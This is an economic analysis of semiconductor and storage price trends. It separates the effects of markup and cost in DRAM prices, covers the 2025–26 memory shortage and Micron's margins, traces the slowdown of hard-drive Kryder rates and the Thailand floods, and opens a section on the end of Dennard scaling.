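Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel attribute most of the 1995 acceleration in DRAM price declines to the markup, which moved by 29 percentage points compared with 20 for cost. On a log scale, where the two effects add exactly, cost instead accounts for slightly more than half of the change. By either calculation, a forecaster who attributed the whole price break to faster technological progress would have overestimated the improvement by about a factor of two.

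The processor results are harder to interpret. The residual accounts for 25 of the 33 percentage points of the faster decline after 1994. The economists think it reflects real improvements in design, such as cache memory (a small store for frequently used data) and faster connections to the rest of the computer. They also think the internet and more demanding software made buyers willing to pay more for speed. This is plausible, but they could not measure either effect directly.

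How much of the slowdown after 2001 is attributed to Intel's markup depends on the year chosen for the split. The markup hit a low in 2001, after the technology bust, so with a split that year it falls in the earlier period and rises in the later one. It then accounts for 16.5 points of the 22.6-point slowdown. With a split at 2000, the markup accounts for only 5 points, and slower cost reduction becomes the main cause. The economists conclude that they can't assign precise weights to the two causes.

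Their finding that the residual hardly mattered in 2001 also depends on measuring in percentage points. In proportional terms, quality improvements beyond the transistor count cut prices by a further 40% a year before 2001 and by 28% a year afterwards. On a log scale, this change accounts for nearly two-fifths of the slowdown.

### Whether technology changed in 1994 and 2001

Cost per transistor can change even when technology does not. When a factory runs below capacity, it spreads its fixed costs over fewer chips. A company that sells more of its expensive products also reports a higher average cost. Economists therefore looked for direct evidence of how fast manufacturing was improving.

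The chip industry measures technological progress by the *technology cycle*, the time needed to cut the width of the smallest feature on a chip by 30%. Such a cut halves the area of each feature, so about twice as many transistors fit in the same space. Measured by when manufacturers first used each new generation of circuit-printing equipment, the cycle averaged three years from 1969 to 1993 and about two years from 1993 to 2005. It did not lengthen after 2001.

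The industry's official roadmap also describes a shift from three-year to two-year cycles. But its 2005 edition changed the date of that shift from the mid-1990s to 1998, about three years after prices began falling faster. The economists settled for dating the shift to somewhere between 1993 and 1998.

The best evidence on the 2001 break comes from Intel's cost figures for its most advanced high-volume chips. Limiting the figures to these chips avoids most of the distortion from changes in product mix, and the figures exclude research and other non-production costs. By this measure, cost per transistor fell steadily by about 35% a year from 1995 to 2005, with no slowdown in 2001.

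Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel concluded that the mid-1990s break partly reflected a real acceleration in technology, though a smaller one than prices suggested. They found no slowdown in technology in 2001, although processor prices had a statistically significant break that year. The 2001 finding is well supported for manufacturing, since the equipment dates and Intel's costs both support it. It is less certain for chip design, which neither source measures.

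### Why memory prices move in cycles

Micron's markup swung much more than Intel's because of how the memory business works. Memory chips are standardised, so a computer maker can usually replace one company's DRAM with another's, and sellers compete mainly on price. A typical cycle goes like this:

1. Demand grows faster than the makers expected. Their factories are already full, so they can't produce much more in the short term, and buyers bid up the price.
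2. High profits persuade several makers to expand at about the same time. A new factory costs billions of dollars and adds a large block of capacity all at once.
3. Building and equipping the factories takes years. Prices stay high in the meantime, which encourages still more investment, and nervous buyers order more than they need.
4. The factories open. Most of their costs are already sunk, so their owners keep them running even at low prices.
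5. Supply exceeds demand and prices collapse. Makers cancel investments, merge or leave the business, until demand catches up and the next shortage begins.

Small imbalances between supply and demand can cause large price swings because buyers have few alternatives. Suppose a 10% price rise makes buyers cut their purchases by only 2%. If demand outgrows supply by 10%, the price has to rise about 60% to close the gap. A glut of the same size would lower it by nearly 40%.

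In 1985 and 1986, Japanese makers flooded the DRAM market and prices fell sharply. Intel and most other American companies stopped making DRAM. According to Fortune (2026), Micron survived partly through cost-cutting and antidumping lawsuits, and political pressure helped bring about a 1986 agreement that set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips sold in the United States.

The cycle that peaked in 1995 is easier to measure. DRAM prices fell by 15% a year before the peak and by 54% a year over the next six years, a total drop of about 99% over those six years. The drop in Micron's markup would have lowered prices by about 60% even if its costs had not changed. From 2001 to 2004, the markup recovered by more than a third, and the price decline slowed to 11% a year.

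These swings almost cancelled out between 1990 and 2004. Micron's markup ended about 3% above where it started, and prices and costs both fell by about 34% a year. The close match is partly luck, because the available data determined the start and end dates. But it suggests that a trend measured over a complete cycle reflects technological progress much more accurately than one measured over half a cycle.

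### The shortage of 2025–26

DRAM prices were already rising in mid-2025. *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, an investor's summary of Micron's results, reports that the company's average DRAM price rose by a low double-digit percentage from one quarter to the next. Later increases were far larger.

Most published figures for the shortage come from the market researcher TrendForce, which reports both forecasts and results. Its price forecasts cover contracts between makers and large buyers. The table separates conventional DRAM from an average that includes *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data quickly.

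| Quarter | Forecast price rise, conventional DRAM | Forecast price rise, including HBM | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2026 | – | – | Industry revenue up 59.5%, with only modest growth in shipments |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 8–13% | Industry revenue up 24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 15–20% | October only: one DDR4 chip up 5.8% |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | – | – |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | – | – |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | – | – |
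| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | – | – |

The second-quarter results come from Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026), and the third-quarter results from Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The forecasts for the second half of 2026 come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), and those for 2027 from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

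Revenue depends on the quantity sold and product mix as well as price, so it is an imperfect check on a price forecast. If prices including HBM had risen 8–13% in the third quarter, shipments would have had to grow 10–15% in three months to produce the reported revenue. That seems high for an industry short of capacity, so prices may have risen more than TrendForce estimated.

Another research company, Counterpoint, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar. Average revenue per unit of memory shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high (4.69 ÷ 1.04). The upper limit of DRAM's normal 95% interval for one year is a 39% rise. On a log scale, the increase was about five standard errors from the forecast. That is similar to the result for the single DDR5 chip whose price rose 5.5-fold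 in eleven months, so the shortage affected the whole market.

Prices for older memory rose too. 东方财富网's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026) gives an average October contract price of $27.50 for an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, up from $26 in September. The same type of chip cost $2.90 in June 2016.

If buyers respond as weakly to price as in the example above, the 4.5-fold price rise requires demand to exceed supply by only about 35% at the old price.

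### Margin and cost in Micron's accounts

Readers can use Micron's accounts to check whether memory became more expensive to produce. *Cost of goods sold* is what the company spent making the products it sold in a quarter. *Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after subtracting that cost.

| Quarter | Revenue | Cost of goods sold | Gross margin | Price ÷ production cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
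| Dec 2024 – Feb 2025 | $8.1 billion | $5.1 billion | 37% | 1.6 |
| Jun – Aug 2025 | $11.3 billion | $6.1 billion | 46% | 1.8 |
| Sep – Nov 2025 | $13.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 56% | 2.3 |
| Dec 2025 – Feb 2026 | $23.9 billion | $6.1 billion | 74% | 3.9 |
| Mar – May 2026 | $41.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 85% | 6.6 |
| Jun – Aug 2026 | $54.2 billion | $7.0 billion | 87% | 7.7 |

The figures for three of these quarters come from Micron's *Record results and outlook reflect strategic value of memory in AI era*. The figures for the summer of 2025 and the two latest quarters are calculated from the revenues and margins in 财联社's *美光第四财季业绩、下季指引均超预期，盘后股价小幅震荡* (2026).

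Between the autumn of 2025 and the following winter, Micron's revenue grew 75% while its production costs grew 2%. Over the year to June–August 2026, revenue grew 4.8-fold while production costs grew 15%.

Estimating cost per bit also requires the number of bits shipped. If Micron's shipments grew 4%, like the industry's, its production cost per bit rose about 10% while its price per bit rose 4.6-fold. If they grew 15%, the cost per bit did not change. In both cases, the margin explains more than nine-tenths of the price rise on a log scale. Micron's financial accounts also include flash memory, so the split between cost and margin could be somewhat different for DRAM alone.

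The Federal Reserve study's formula leads to a similar conclusion. Micron's operating margin rose from 32.3% to 80.7% in a year, as 박 (2026), in *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'*, reported, which means that its markup rose from 1.5 to 5.2. That is a 3.5-fold increase in one year, compared with a doubling over the five years to 1995. (This calculation omits the study's adjustment for stock options, and it counts research and administration as costs.)

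Micron earns a higher margin on memory for phones and personal computers than on memory for AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*, the operating margin of the division that supplies phones and personal computers rose from 29% to 88% in a year, even though it was the only one of the company's four divisions to ship less memory. The cloud memory division had the smallest increase, from 48% to 76%. Micron's average flash price also rose about 80% in one quarter in spring 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). DRAM and flash use different manufacturing processes, so a technical problem with one would not explain a simultaneous rise in both.

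None of this points to a break in memory technology. Production costs per bit may have stopped falling during the year, which would be poor by historical standards. But one year is too short to establish a trend, and a shift towards products that cost more to make could have the same effect. If competition returned Micron's gross margin to its summer 2025 level and costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by 76%.

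### The case for another cycle

Fortune (2026) describes memory as historically the most "brutally cyclical" part of the chip industry. Morningstar's *Micron Is Surfing the AI Upcycle* also describes the DRAM and flash markets as highly cyclical. It predicts a peak ahead and considers Micron vulnerable to downturns that reduce its shipments, prices and profits.

Several signs fit the late stage of a boom. Evertiq reports that price rises are slowing and that TrendForce thinks computer and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. Evertiq also reports that computer makers are buying aggressively because they expect memory to be scarce in 2027. These purchases add to demand now but reduce it later, while the buyers use up their stocks.

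High prices are also attracting new supply. Chinese maker CXMT's quarterly DRAM revenue nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026, from $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion, and its market share rose from 7.6% to 9.5%. Higher prices explain much of that revenue growth, but they also give CXMT money to expand. EconoTimes reports that most of China's planned new chip-making capacity should be available within two years and could push down DRAM contract prices.

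The timing is less certain. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers add capacity. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Micron expects even tighter supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026). But makers tend to expect continued shortages during a boom, which is partly why they overbuild.

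### The case for a lasting change

The argument that this time is different begins with demand. Micron said in its *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) that in 2026 data centres would for the first time account for more than half of the industry's memory demand. The largest cloud companies can pay much more for memory than phone makers can, because opening an AI data centre late costs them more than paying higher memory prices.

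TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that these companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory's share of it will rise from 47% to 68%. That would mean spending on memory more than doubles in 2027, while spending on everything else, including buildings and other hardware, falls about 9%. Cloud companies can't make much use of extra memory without processors and power to go with it, so the forecast looks more like a warning about where current prices lead than a likely outcome.

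Long-term agreements are a more substantial change. Buyers now have price ceilings on nearly half of the DRAM they purchase, according to TrendForce. Micron's long-term contract liabilities, mainly customers' advance payments for deliveries more than a year away, grew from $0.57 billion to $12.9 billion in one quarter, 财联社 reported. Firm commitments could let makers plan their factories around known demand and build less on speculation, which would weaken the second step of the cycle.

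These agreements have not yet been through a glut. A price ceiling protects buyers if prices rise, but makers would need minimum prices or firm purchase volumes to protect them if prices fall. Customers who signed near the top of the market will want to renegotiate if prices collapse. Advance payments make it more expensive for them to back out, but even $12.9 billion is less than 25% of Micron's revenue for one quarter.

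The third part of the argument is that makers have moved production to HBM and other server memory, leaving less for phones and personal computers. HBM also takes more factory capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM, so the shift reduces the total supply of memory. Micron has already signed contracts for most of its 2027 HBM output, according to 박.

The shift from ordinary memory to HBM may slow on its own, because ordinary memory has become so profitable. At autumn contract prices, a gigabit costs about $3.00 in a DDR5 chip and $3.44 in an older DDR4 chip. TrendForce's 2027 price range for HBM4, the newest generation, is $3.00 to $5.50 per gigabit, according to EconoTimes. With the gap this small, makers have less reason to convert more ordinary production to HBM.

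Strong demand does not prevent a price cycle. Demand for computers was strong in the late 1990s, and DRAM prices held nearly steady from 1998 to 2000 before collapsing in 2001. A better reason to expect high margins to last is that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron earn 87% of DRAM revenue, and three companies can hold back investment more easily than a dozen could. CXMT could still undercut them if it expands quickly enough.

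Even if the change lasts, it will probably be a level shift in price. Margins can settle at a higher level, but they can't keep multiplying every year, because buyers would run out of money. Once margins settle, prices will again follow production costs. A lasting change in the trend rate would require those costs to fall more slowly, and the arguments about demand and contracts give no reason to expect that.

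### What data would decide between them

The most useful measure is production cost per bit, calculated separately for DRAM and HBM. Profit margins don't affect it, so it shows whether the technology trend has changed. An analyst can update it every quarter from company accounts if the makers also disclose how many bits they shipped. If the cost keeps falling through the shortage, that would rule out most explanations based on technology. If it stays flat for several years at full production and with a similar product mix, the trend rate has probably changed.

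Margins will be informative only after substantial new capacity has opened. If this is an ordinary cycle, Micron's gross margin should return to about the 41% it earned in fiscal 2025. If it stays at, say, 65% while supply is ample, that would be good evidence of a lasting shift. Even at a 65% margin, prices would fall by 63% from their summer 2026 level, so a price collapse alone would not prove that the old market had returned.

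Other data could give an earlier indication:

- **Inventories.** Suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026. Rising stocks at both makers and buyers would suggest that some of the demand came from hoarding.
- **Spot prices**, which small buyers pay for immediate delivery. These should fall before contract prices do. Contracts with ceilings adjust slowly, so a contract price index may keep rising after the market has turned.
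- **The terms of long-term agreements.** Minimum prices, fixed volumes and penalties for cancelling would all support the case for a lasting change. So would evidence that customers kept to their agreements when spot prices were lower.
- **Factory plans by product.** The case for a cycle depends on how much ordinary DRAM capacity opens in 2027 and 2028, and on whether makers convert any HBM production back.
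- **Cloud companies' actual spending**, compared with the 50% rise that TrendForce forecast for 2027.

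## Telling a lasting slowdown from a supply shock in hard drive prices

Profit margins account for most of the recent rise in memory prices. Hard drive prices are harder to interpret because a lasting slowdown and a supply shock overlapped. Drive technology started to improve more slowly around 2010. Then, in October 2011, floods in Thailand destroyed about 40% of the world's capacity to make drives, and prices nearly doubled. For two years, the floods were a plausible explanation for why storage had stopped getting cheaper.

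### Three decades of Kryder's law

*Kryder's law* is the observation that the number of bits on a square inch of disk doubles about every two years. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* traces the name to a 2005 magazine interview with Mark Kryder, then chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate. People soon applied the law to prices too. A gigabyte of disk storage cost over $1 million in 1981 and less than 5 cents in 2011, according to *Farming Hard Drives*, the online backup company Backblaze's account of its own purchases. That is an average fall of 43% a year.

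The *Kryder rate* is the yearly percentage fall in the price of a gigabyte. The usual figure for those decades is 30% to 40%, somewhat lower than Backblaze's endpoints imply and lower than the 44% equivalent to Farmer and Lafond's trend rate of −0.58. Whether the later slowdown was statistically significant depends on which of these rates is used.

In *Talk at Seagate*, David Rosenthal (2014) describes how archivists came to treat long-term storage as practically free. Suppose an archive replaces its drives every four years, ignoring interest and running costs. At a Kryder rate of 40%, each set of drives costs 13% as much as the last, so all future replacements together add only 15% to the cost of the first set. At a Kryder rate of 13%, each set costs 57% as much as the last, and the replacements add 134%.

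### Bits per square inch and dollars per gigabyte

Kryder's law is about density, and density is only one influence on price. A drive contains a stack of disks called *platters*, so

cost per gigabyte = cost of the drive ÷ (gigabytes per platter × number of platters)

Higher density puts more gigabytes on each platter. If nothing else changes, a 40% rise in density cuts the cost per gigabyte by 29% (1 − 1/1.4), and a 20% rise by 17%. *The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) equates a 40% rise in density with a 40% fall in cost, which overstates how fast prices should drop.

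Rosenthal (2012), in *Bits per square inch vs. Dollars per GB*, reports a co-author's analysis in which density explained about three-quarters of the fall in price over roughly two decades. He suggests that the rest came from better manufacturing, shrinking profit margins and growing sales, which spread fixed costs over more drives. By late 2012, however, the next recording technology was proving very hard to manufacture, margins had risen and sales were falling. The fall in prices could therefore slow even more than the growth in density did.

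The price per terabyte can also fall faster than growth in capacity per platter would explain. Warbiany (2025) compares two Western Digital drives, a five-platter, 6-terabyte model from 2014 and an eleven-platter, 32-terabyte model from 2024. Capacity per platter grew 2.4-fold, or about 9% a year, which alone would have cut the cost per terabyte by about 8% a year. But the company's inflation-adjusted price per terabyte in that part of the market fell 81% over the decade, or 15% a year. Extra platters accounted for most of the difference. In 2012, Rosenthal and colleagues underestimated this source of savings because they thought manufacturers could add very few more platters without an expensive redesign.

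### Why progress slowed around 2010

Drives at the time used *perpendicular magnetic recording*. Engineers fit more bits on a platter by shrinking the magnetic grains that store them, but ordinary heat can flip the magnetisation of grains that are too small and erase the data. The planned successor was *heat-assisted magnetic recording* (HAMR), which uses a laser to heat a tiny spot on the platter so that the drive can write to a smaller area.

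Drive makers had expected to switch to HAMR by early 2010, but it proved far more difficult and expensive than they had predicted. By 2012 the industry had cut the density growth forecast in its roadmap from 40% a year to no more than 20% for the next five years. Meanwhile, makers got more capacity from the old technology by overlapping the tracks on a platter like roof shingles, though a drive built this way can't rewrite one track without disturbing its neighbours.

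Rosenthal gives a more general reason to expect a slowdown. Each recording technology improves quickly and then levels off, and the smooth curve of Kryder's law is made up of a series of these S-shaped curves. Engineers make the easy transitions first, so each new one costs more than the last. To earn back the investment, makers have to keep each technology on the market for longer, which lowers the Kryder rate. If this is right, the slowdown should be gradual, and no single year is the correct break date.

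### The floods and the recovery

In September 2011 Backblaze could buy a 3-terabyte Hitachi drive for about $130. In November the same model cost $249 and was hard to find. Given the volatility that Farmer and Lafond estimated for hard drives, a 92% rise in two months is between five and six standard errors from the trend. That is a much larger statistical deviation than any the slowdown produced, but it didn't help predict how fast drives would improve in future.

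The market took two years to recover, though industry commentators had expected it to take three months to a year. Backblaze switched manufacturers, removed drives from the cases of cheaper external models, and asked friends and customers to buy drives for it in shops. Even so, its average cost rose as high as 6.4 cents per gigabyte and didn't return to its September 2011 level of 4.4 cents until September 2013.

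A return to the old price is not a return to the old trend. At a Kryder rate of 30% to 40%, the price in September 2013 should have been between 1.6 and 2.2 cents, so Backblaze was still paying two to three times the trend price. There were three possibilities:

- If the floods had only interrupted the trend, prices would now fall unusually fast until they caught up with the old line.
- If the floods had caused a level shift, prices would resume falling at 30% to 40% a year from their higher starting point.
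- If the trend itself had slowed, prices would fall at some lower rate.

Backblaze's later purchases show fairly clearly whether the slowdown was lasting or came from a supply shock. The prices below come from its reports and Klein (2017), *HDD Cost/GB Calculated on 75,000 Drives*. The last row uses Backblaze's *Hard Drive Cost Per Gigabyte*.

| Period | Price per gigabyte | Average yearly fall |
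|---|---|---|
| January 2009 – September 2011 | 11 to 4.4 cents | 29% |
| September 2011 – September 2013 | 4.4 to 4.4 cents | 0% |
| September 2013 – January 2017 | 4.4 to 2.8 cents | 13% |
| Late 2017 – November 2022 | 3.3 to 1.4 cents | 15% |

(The apparent rise during 2017 is probably a mix effect. Backblaze had moved to 8-terabyte drives, which in mid-2017 still cost slightly more per gigabyte than its older 4-terabyte ones.)

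Only a slower trend fits the 13% fall after September 2013. Any flood premium still in the price then would have steepened the later decline, so this comparison, if anything, understates the slowdown. From September 2013 to November 2022 the trend rate averaged −0.12, which is 3.6 standard errors from Farmer and Lafond's −0.58. The difference shrinks to 1.8 standard errors if the old Kryder rate was only 30%, but by then the engineering evidence also indicated a slowdown.

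Backblaze's figures are less helpful for dating the start of the slowdown. Prices fell from about 6 cents in January 2011 to 4.4 cents in September, a rate of roughly 37% a year. That drop doesn't support the claim that the slowing started in 2010, but one company's rounded averages over eight months aren't enough to refute it.

### The part played by mergers

By 2012 mergers had left Western Digital and Seagate with more than 85% of the market. Rosenthal and colleagues report that margins rose from about 6% before the floods to about 16% afterwards at Western Digital, and from about 3% to about 37% at Seagate. If these are margins after all costs, and costs did not change, prices would have risen by 12% at Western Digital and 54% at Seagate.

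That is a substantial level shift, but too small to account for prices several times above the old trend. It also can't explain a decade of slower price decline, because margins would have had to keep growing throughout. The cost of moving to HAMR was one of the reasons for the mergers, so the slowdown in density may have contributed to the loss of competition as well as resulting from it.

Backblaze concluded in 2022 that consolidation among drive manufacturers had not stopped prices from falling, but that nobody could say how much further they would have fallen without it. This seems right, because with so few manufacturers, there is no similar market that stayed competitive to use as a comparison.

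### The 2014 projections

Preeti Gupta of the University of California, Santa Cruz, fitted a line to disk prices up to 2010 and compared it with later prices. Gupta, Wildani and colleagues (2014) reported in *An Economic Perspective of Disk vs. Flash Media in Archival Storage* that disk had become over seven times as expensive as on the old trend. Rosenthal published the chart with two projections, one using the industry's forecast of a 20% Kryder rate and the other a more pessimistic 10%. Under these projections, prices in 2020 would be between 130 and 300 times the old trend.

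The error formula for a random walk shows how surprising a sevenfold gap is. Suppose a forecaster in 2010 had Farmer and Lafond's 19 yearly changes, with a K of 0.32, and predicted the price four years ahead:

- The gap is ln 7, or 1.95 in logs.
- The standard error is 0.32 × √(4 + 16/19), or 0.70.
- The gap is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, for a P value of about 0.01.

This is equivalent to comparing the average change in the four years after 2010 with the average in the 19 years before. It has the same weakness, because Gupta chose 2010 after seeing the data. The cut-off for a break date found by searching is about 2.95 standard errors, and the sevenfold gap falls just short of it.

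The sevenfold figure also depends on a very steep old trend. For the gap to grow from 7 to between 130 and 300 in six years, while actual prices fell 20% or 10% a year, the old line must have been falling about 51% a year. Gentler versions of the old trend, starting from the same price in 2010, give much smaller gaps:

| Old Kryder rate | Price in 2014 relative to old trend | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|
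| 51% (implied by the projections) | 7.0 times | 2.8 |
| 44% (Farmer and Lafond) | 4.0 times | 2.0 |
| 40% | 3.0 times | 1.6 |
| 30% | 1.6 times | 0.7 |

So a forecaster in 2014 could have found anything from a clear break to nothing unusual in the same prices. Multiples of the old trend price become even less reliable over time. In November 2022 Backblaze was paying about 210 times the trend price if the old trend was a 44% yearly fall from September 2011, but only 18 times if it was a 30% yearly fall.

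The projected yearly rates are a much better test because they don't depend on the old trend. Three years later, Rosenthal checked them against Backblaze's charts and read the price as about 5 cents in 2013 and half that in 2017. A 10% Kryder rate would have given about 3.2 cents and a 20% rate about 2 cents, so the actual price was between the two. Later declines were also within that range. Backblaze's prices fell about 15% a year from late 2017 to 2022, and Western Digital's fell 15% a year after inflation from 2014 to 2024. The forecast has held up well over ten years, although 10% to 20% is a fairly wide range.

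### What a forecaster could have known at the time

Price data could not have revealed a lasting slowdown in 2010. Even if the trend rate for hard drives had halved that year, the change would have taken about seven years to reach two standard errors. The available warning was that a new technology, HAMR, was due and had not arrived. Many well-informed people didn't change their forecasts because of this. Kryder himself predicted in 2009 that a small drive with two platters would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020. Five years later, such platters held 0.5 to 0.67 terabytes each, while his forecast implied more than 20 by 2020. According to Rosenthal, people still widely regarded Kryder rates of 30% to 40% as a law of nature in early 2011.

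A reasonable forecast in 2010 would have kept the old trend as its central case but treated a slowdown as a serious possibility. Princeton University's storage service may have done something similar. In its economic model, prices fell 20% a year, and a one-time payment of twice the initial storage cost was enough to keep data forever. But the service charged $3,000 per terabyte, about 30 times the retail price of a drive.

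By 2012 the floods had raised prices, so a break test would mostly have detected that shock. But the engineering evidence for a lasting slowdown had become strong. Rosenthal and colleagues predicted one without relying on the price spike. They cited the delay to HAMR, the reduced roadmap, the mergers, and the shift from desktop computers to laptops and tablets, which threatened the sales volumes that had kept large drives cheap. They also warned, correctly, that even the 20% roadmap might be optimistic.

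The sensible approach in 2012 was to forecast the flood premium and the trend separately, because the premium depended on how fast factories reopened and how long margins stayed high, while the trend depended on density. Someone who forecast them together would have either expected prices to return fully to the old trend line or extrapolated from two years of flat prices.

In 2014, the evidence pointed to a lasting slowdown. Factories were running again and Backblaze's costs had been back at their old level for months, but prices were still not catching up with the earlier trend. Although the statistical test was borderline, it agreed with a prediction engineers had made two years earlier for independent reasons, and together these were enough to justify dropping the old Kryder rate.

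It did not justify expecting prices to stop falling, as Backblaze did three years later. Klein announced in 2017 that "the race to zero is over: nobody won". After about three years on sale, 6-terabyte drives had still not become cheaper per gigabyte than 4-terabyte ones, which had never happened with earlier sizes. Over the next five years the price Backblaze paid per gigabyte fell by 56%, and the company admitted it had been wrong. It then forecast 1 cent per gigabyte by mid-2025, which required a fall of about 13% a year, slightly slower than the 15% of the previous five years. That forecast was probably wrong too, because prices had started to rise.

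### Rising prices in 2025 and 2026

*Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar, 2026) tracks the price of one unchanged product, a 20-terabyte Western Digital external drive, at one shop. It cost $249.99 in November 2024, $279.99 in May 2025 and $549.99 in November 2026, when it was supposedly on sale. This is a matched-model index with a single model, so changes in quality can't explain the increase. The November 2026 price works out to $27.50 per terabyte, compared with the $18.00 per terabyte Kretzschmar paid for 10-terabyte drives in 2018.

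Business buyers face rising prices too. Contract prices had risen for five quarters in a row by June 2026, according to TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026), because makers were supplying data centres first and leaving other customers short. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that a 30-terabyte drive went from $495 to $1,216 in about a year. Those prices come from VDURA, which sells storage systems combining flash and hard drives and so has an interest in how the two compare.

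The manufacturers' accounts show much smaller increases. Western Digital says in its annual report for the year to July 2026 that its average price per exabyte (a million terabytes) rose 8% for cloud customers, who provide about nine-tenths of its revenue. Seagate reported in its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that quarterly revenue had grown 48% in a year while the capacity it shipped had grown 34%, which works out to about 10% more revenue per terabyte.

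| | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One 20-terabyte external drive, retail | November 2024 – November 2026 | +120% |
| 30-terabyte drive, VDURA's index | Q3 2025 – August 2026 | +146% |
| Western Digital, price per terabyte, cloud | Fiscal 2025 – fiscal 2026 | +8% |
| Seagate, revenue per terabyte | Spring quarter 2025 – 2026 | +10% |
| Western Digital, production cost per terabyte | Fiscal 2025 – fiscal 2026 | about −10% |
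| Seagate, production cost per terabyte | Spring quarter 2025 – 2026 | at least −14% |

Two things can explain most of the difference between shop prices and company averages. Large customers buy under long-term contracts, leaving small buyers to compete for the remaining drives. Customers are also switching to bigger drives, which cost less per terabyte. Alpha Spread's *Seagate Technology Holdings PLC*, a summary of the company's results, describes Seagate raising the price of the same drive at each contract renewal even as the company's average price per terabyte fell. The company averages reflect the price of a typical terabyte, while the retail drive is a single product in the tightest part of the market.

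The last two rows of the table are calculated from profit margins. Western Digital reported that its gross margin rose from 38.8% to 48.9%, so its production costs fell from 61.2% of the price to 51.1%. With prices up 8%, the cost per terabyte fell about 10%. Seagate's gross profit more than doubled over the year and reached 52.7% of revenue, so its production costs grew by less than 15%, while its shipments grew 34%.

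Costs were thus still falling about as fast as prices had fallen since 2013. One year is too short to estimate a trend, and some of the saving came from the switch to bigger drives. But nothing in either company's accounts suggests that drives have become harder to improve. As with memory, prices rose because margins rose.

Those margins could last for some time. In 2022 and 2023 the storage industry had one of the worst slumps in its history, and makers then cut production and began building drives only to order. Trantham (2024), in a presentation for Seagate, warned that a fast recovery could leave storage in short supply. That shortage came, and Seagate still plans to keep the number of drives it makes roughly constant and to grow by putting more data on each one. It has already allocated most of its data-centre output into 2028. Supply recovered after the floods as factories reopened,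 but this time the makers have chosen not to add factories.

If margins returned to normal, the size of the price drop would depend on the buyer. At fiscal 2025 margins and current costs, Western Digital's average price would fall by about 17%. The external drive's price would have to fall by 55% to return to its November 2024 level.

High margins could also hide an improvement in the technology, much as the floods hid a slowdown. HAMR, which makers had expected by early 2010, accounted for about 40% of the data-centre capacity Seagate was shipping in mid-2026. The company plans to send customers drives with more than 5 terabytes per platter for testing in late 2027. Western Digital's 2024 drive held 2.9 terabytes per platter, so density would have grown by about 20% a year, twice the rate of the previous decade. Drive makers have missed such targets before. If Seagate meets this one, production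 cost per terabyte should start to fall faster well before shop prices do.

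## What the end of Dennard scaling changed and what it left unchanged

Progress in hard drives slowed because the next recording technology arrived late, whereas processors ran into a physical limit. Until the early 2000s, each generation of smaller transistors was faster and used less power, a pattern engineers call *Dennard scaling*. When it ended, around 2004, processor clock speeds stopped rising almost at once. But chipmakers kept fitting more transistors on each chip, and computing kept getting cheaper, at a rate that depended on the kind of work.

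### Dennard's rules for shrinking a transistor

A transistor on a chip is a switch that a voltage turns on and off. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed how to shrink one without changing how it behaves. The designer divides every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, κ, and multiplies the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same.

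They tested this with κ = 5, scaling a typical commercial transistor with a 5-micrometre channel down to one with a 1-micrometre channel. After they rescaled current and voltage by five, the measurements for the two devices were nearly identical.

Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy proportional to CV², where C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt) and V is the voltage. Power is that energy multiplied by the number of switches per second. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value before the shrink. A 30% shrink is one normal generation of chips.

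| | Rule | Shrink to a fifth | 30% shrink | 30% shrink, same voltage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Capacitance | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Switching speed | κ | 5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ | 0.008 | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.04 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | κ² | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

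Under Dennard's rules, a chip of the same size gets twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat. If the voltage stays the same, the heat doubles, and it still rises by about 40% if the designer gives up the extra speed.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, designers have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor below its threshold still lets through a small *leakage current*, which grows exponentially as the threshold falls. In a typical transistor, lowering the threshold by 0.1 volts multiplies the leakage by about ten. Shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce this rate, which depends on temperature.

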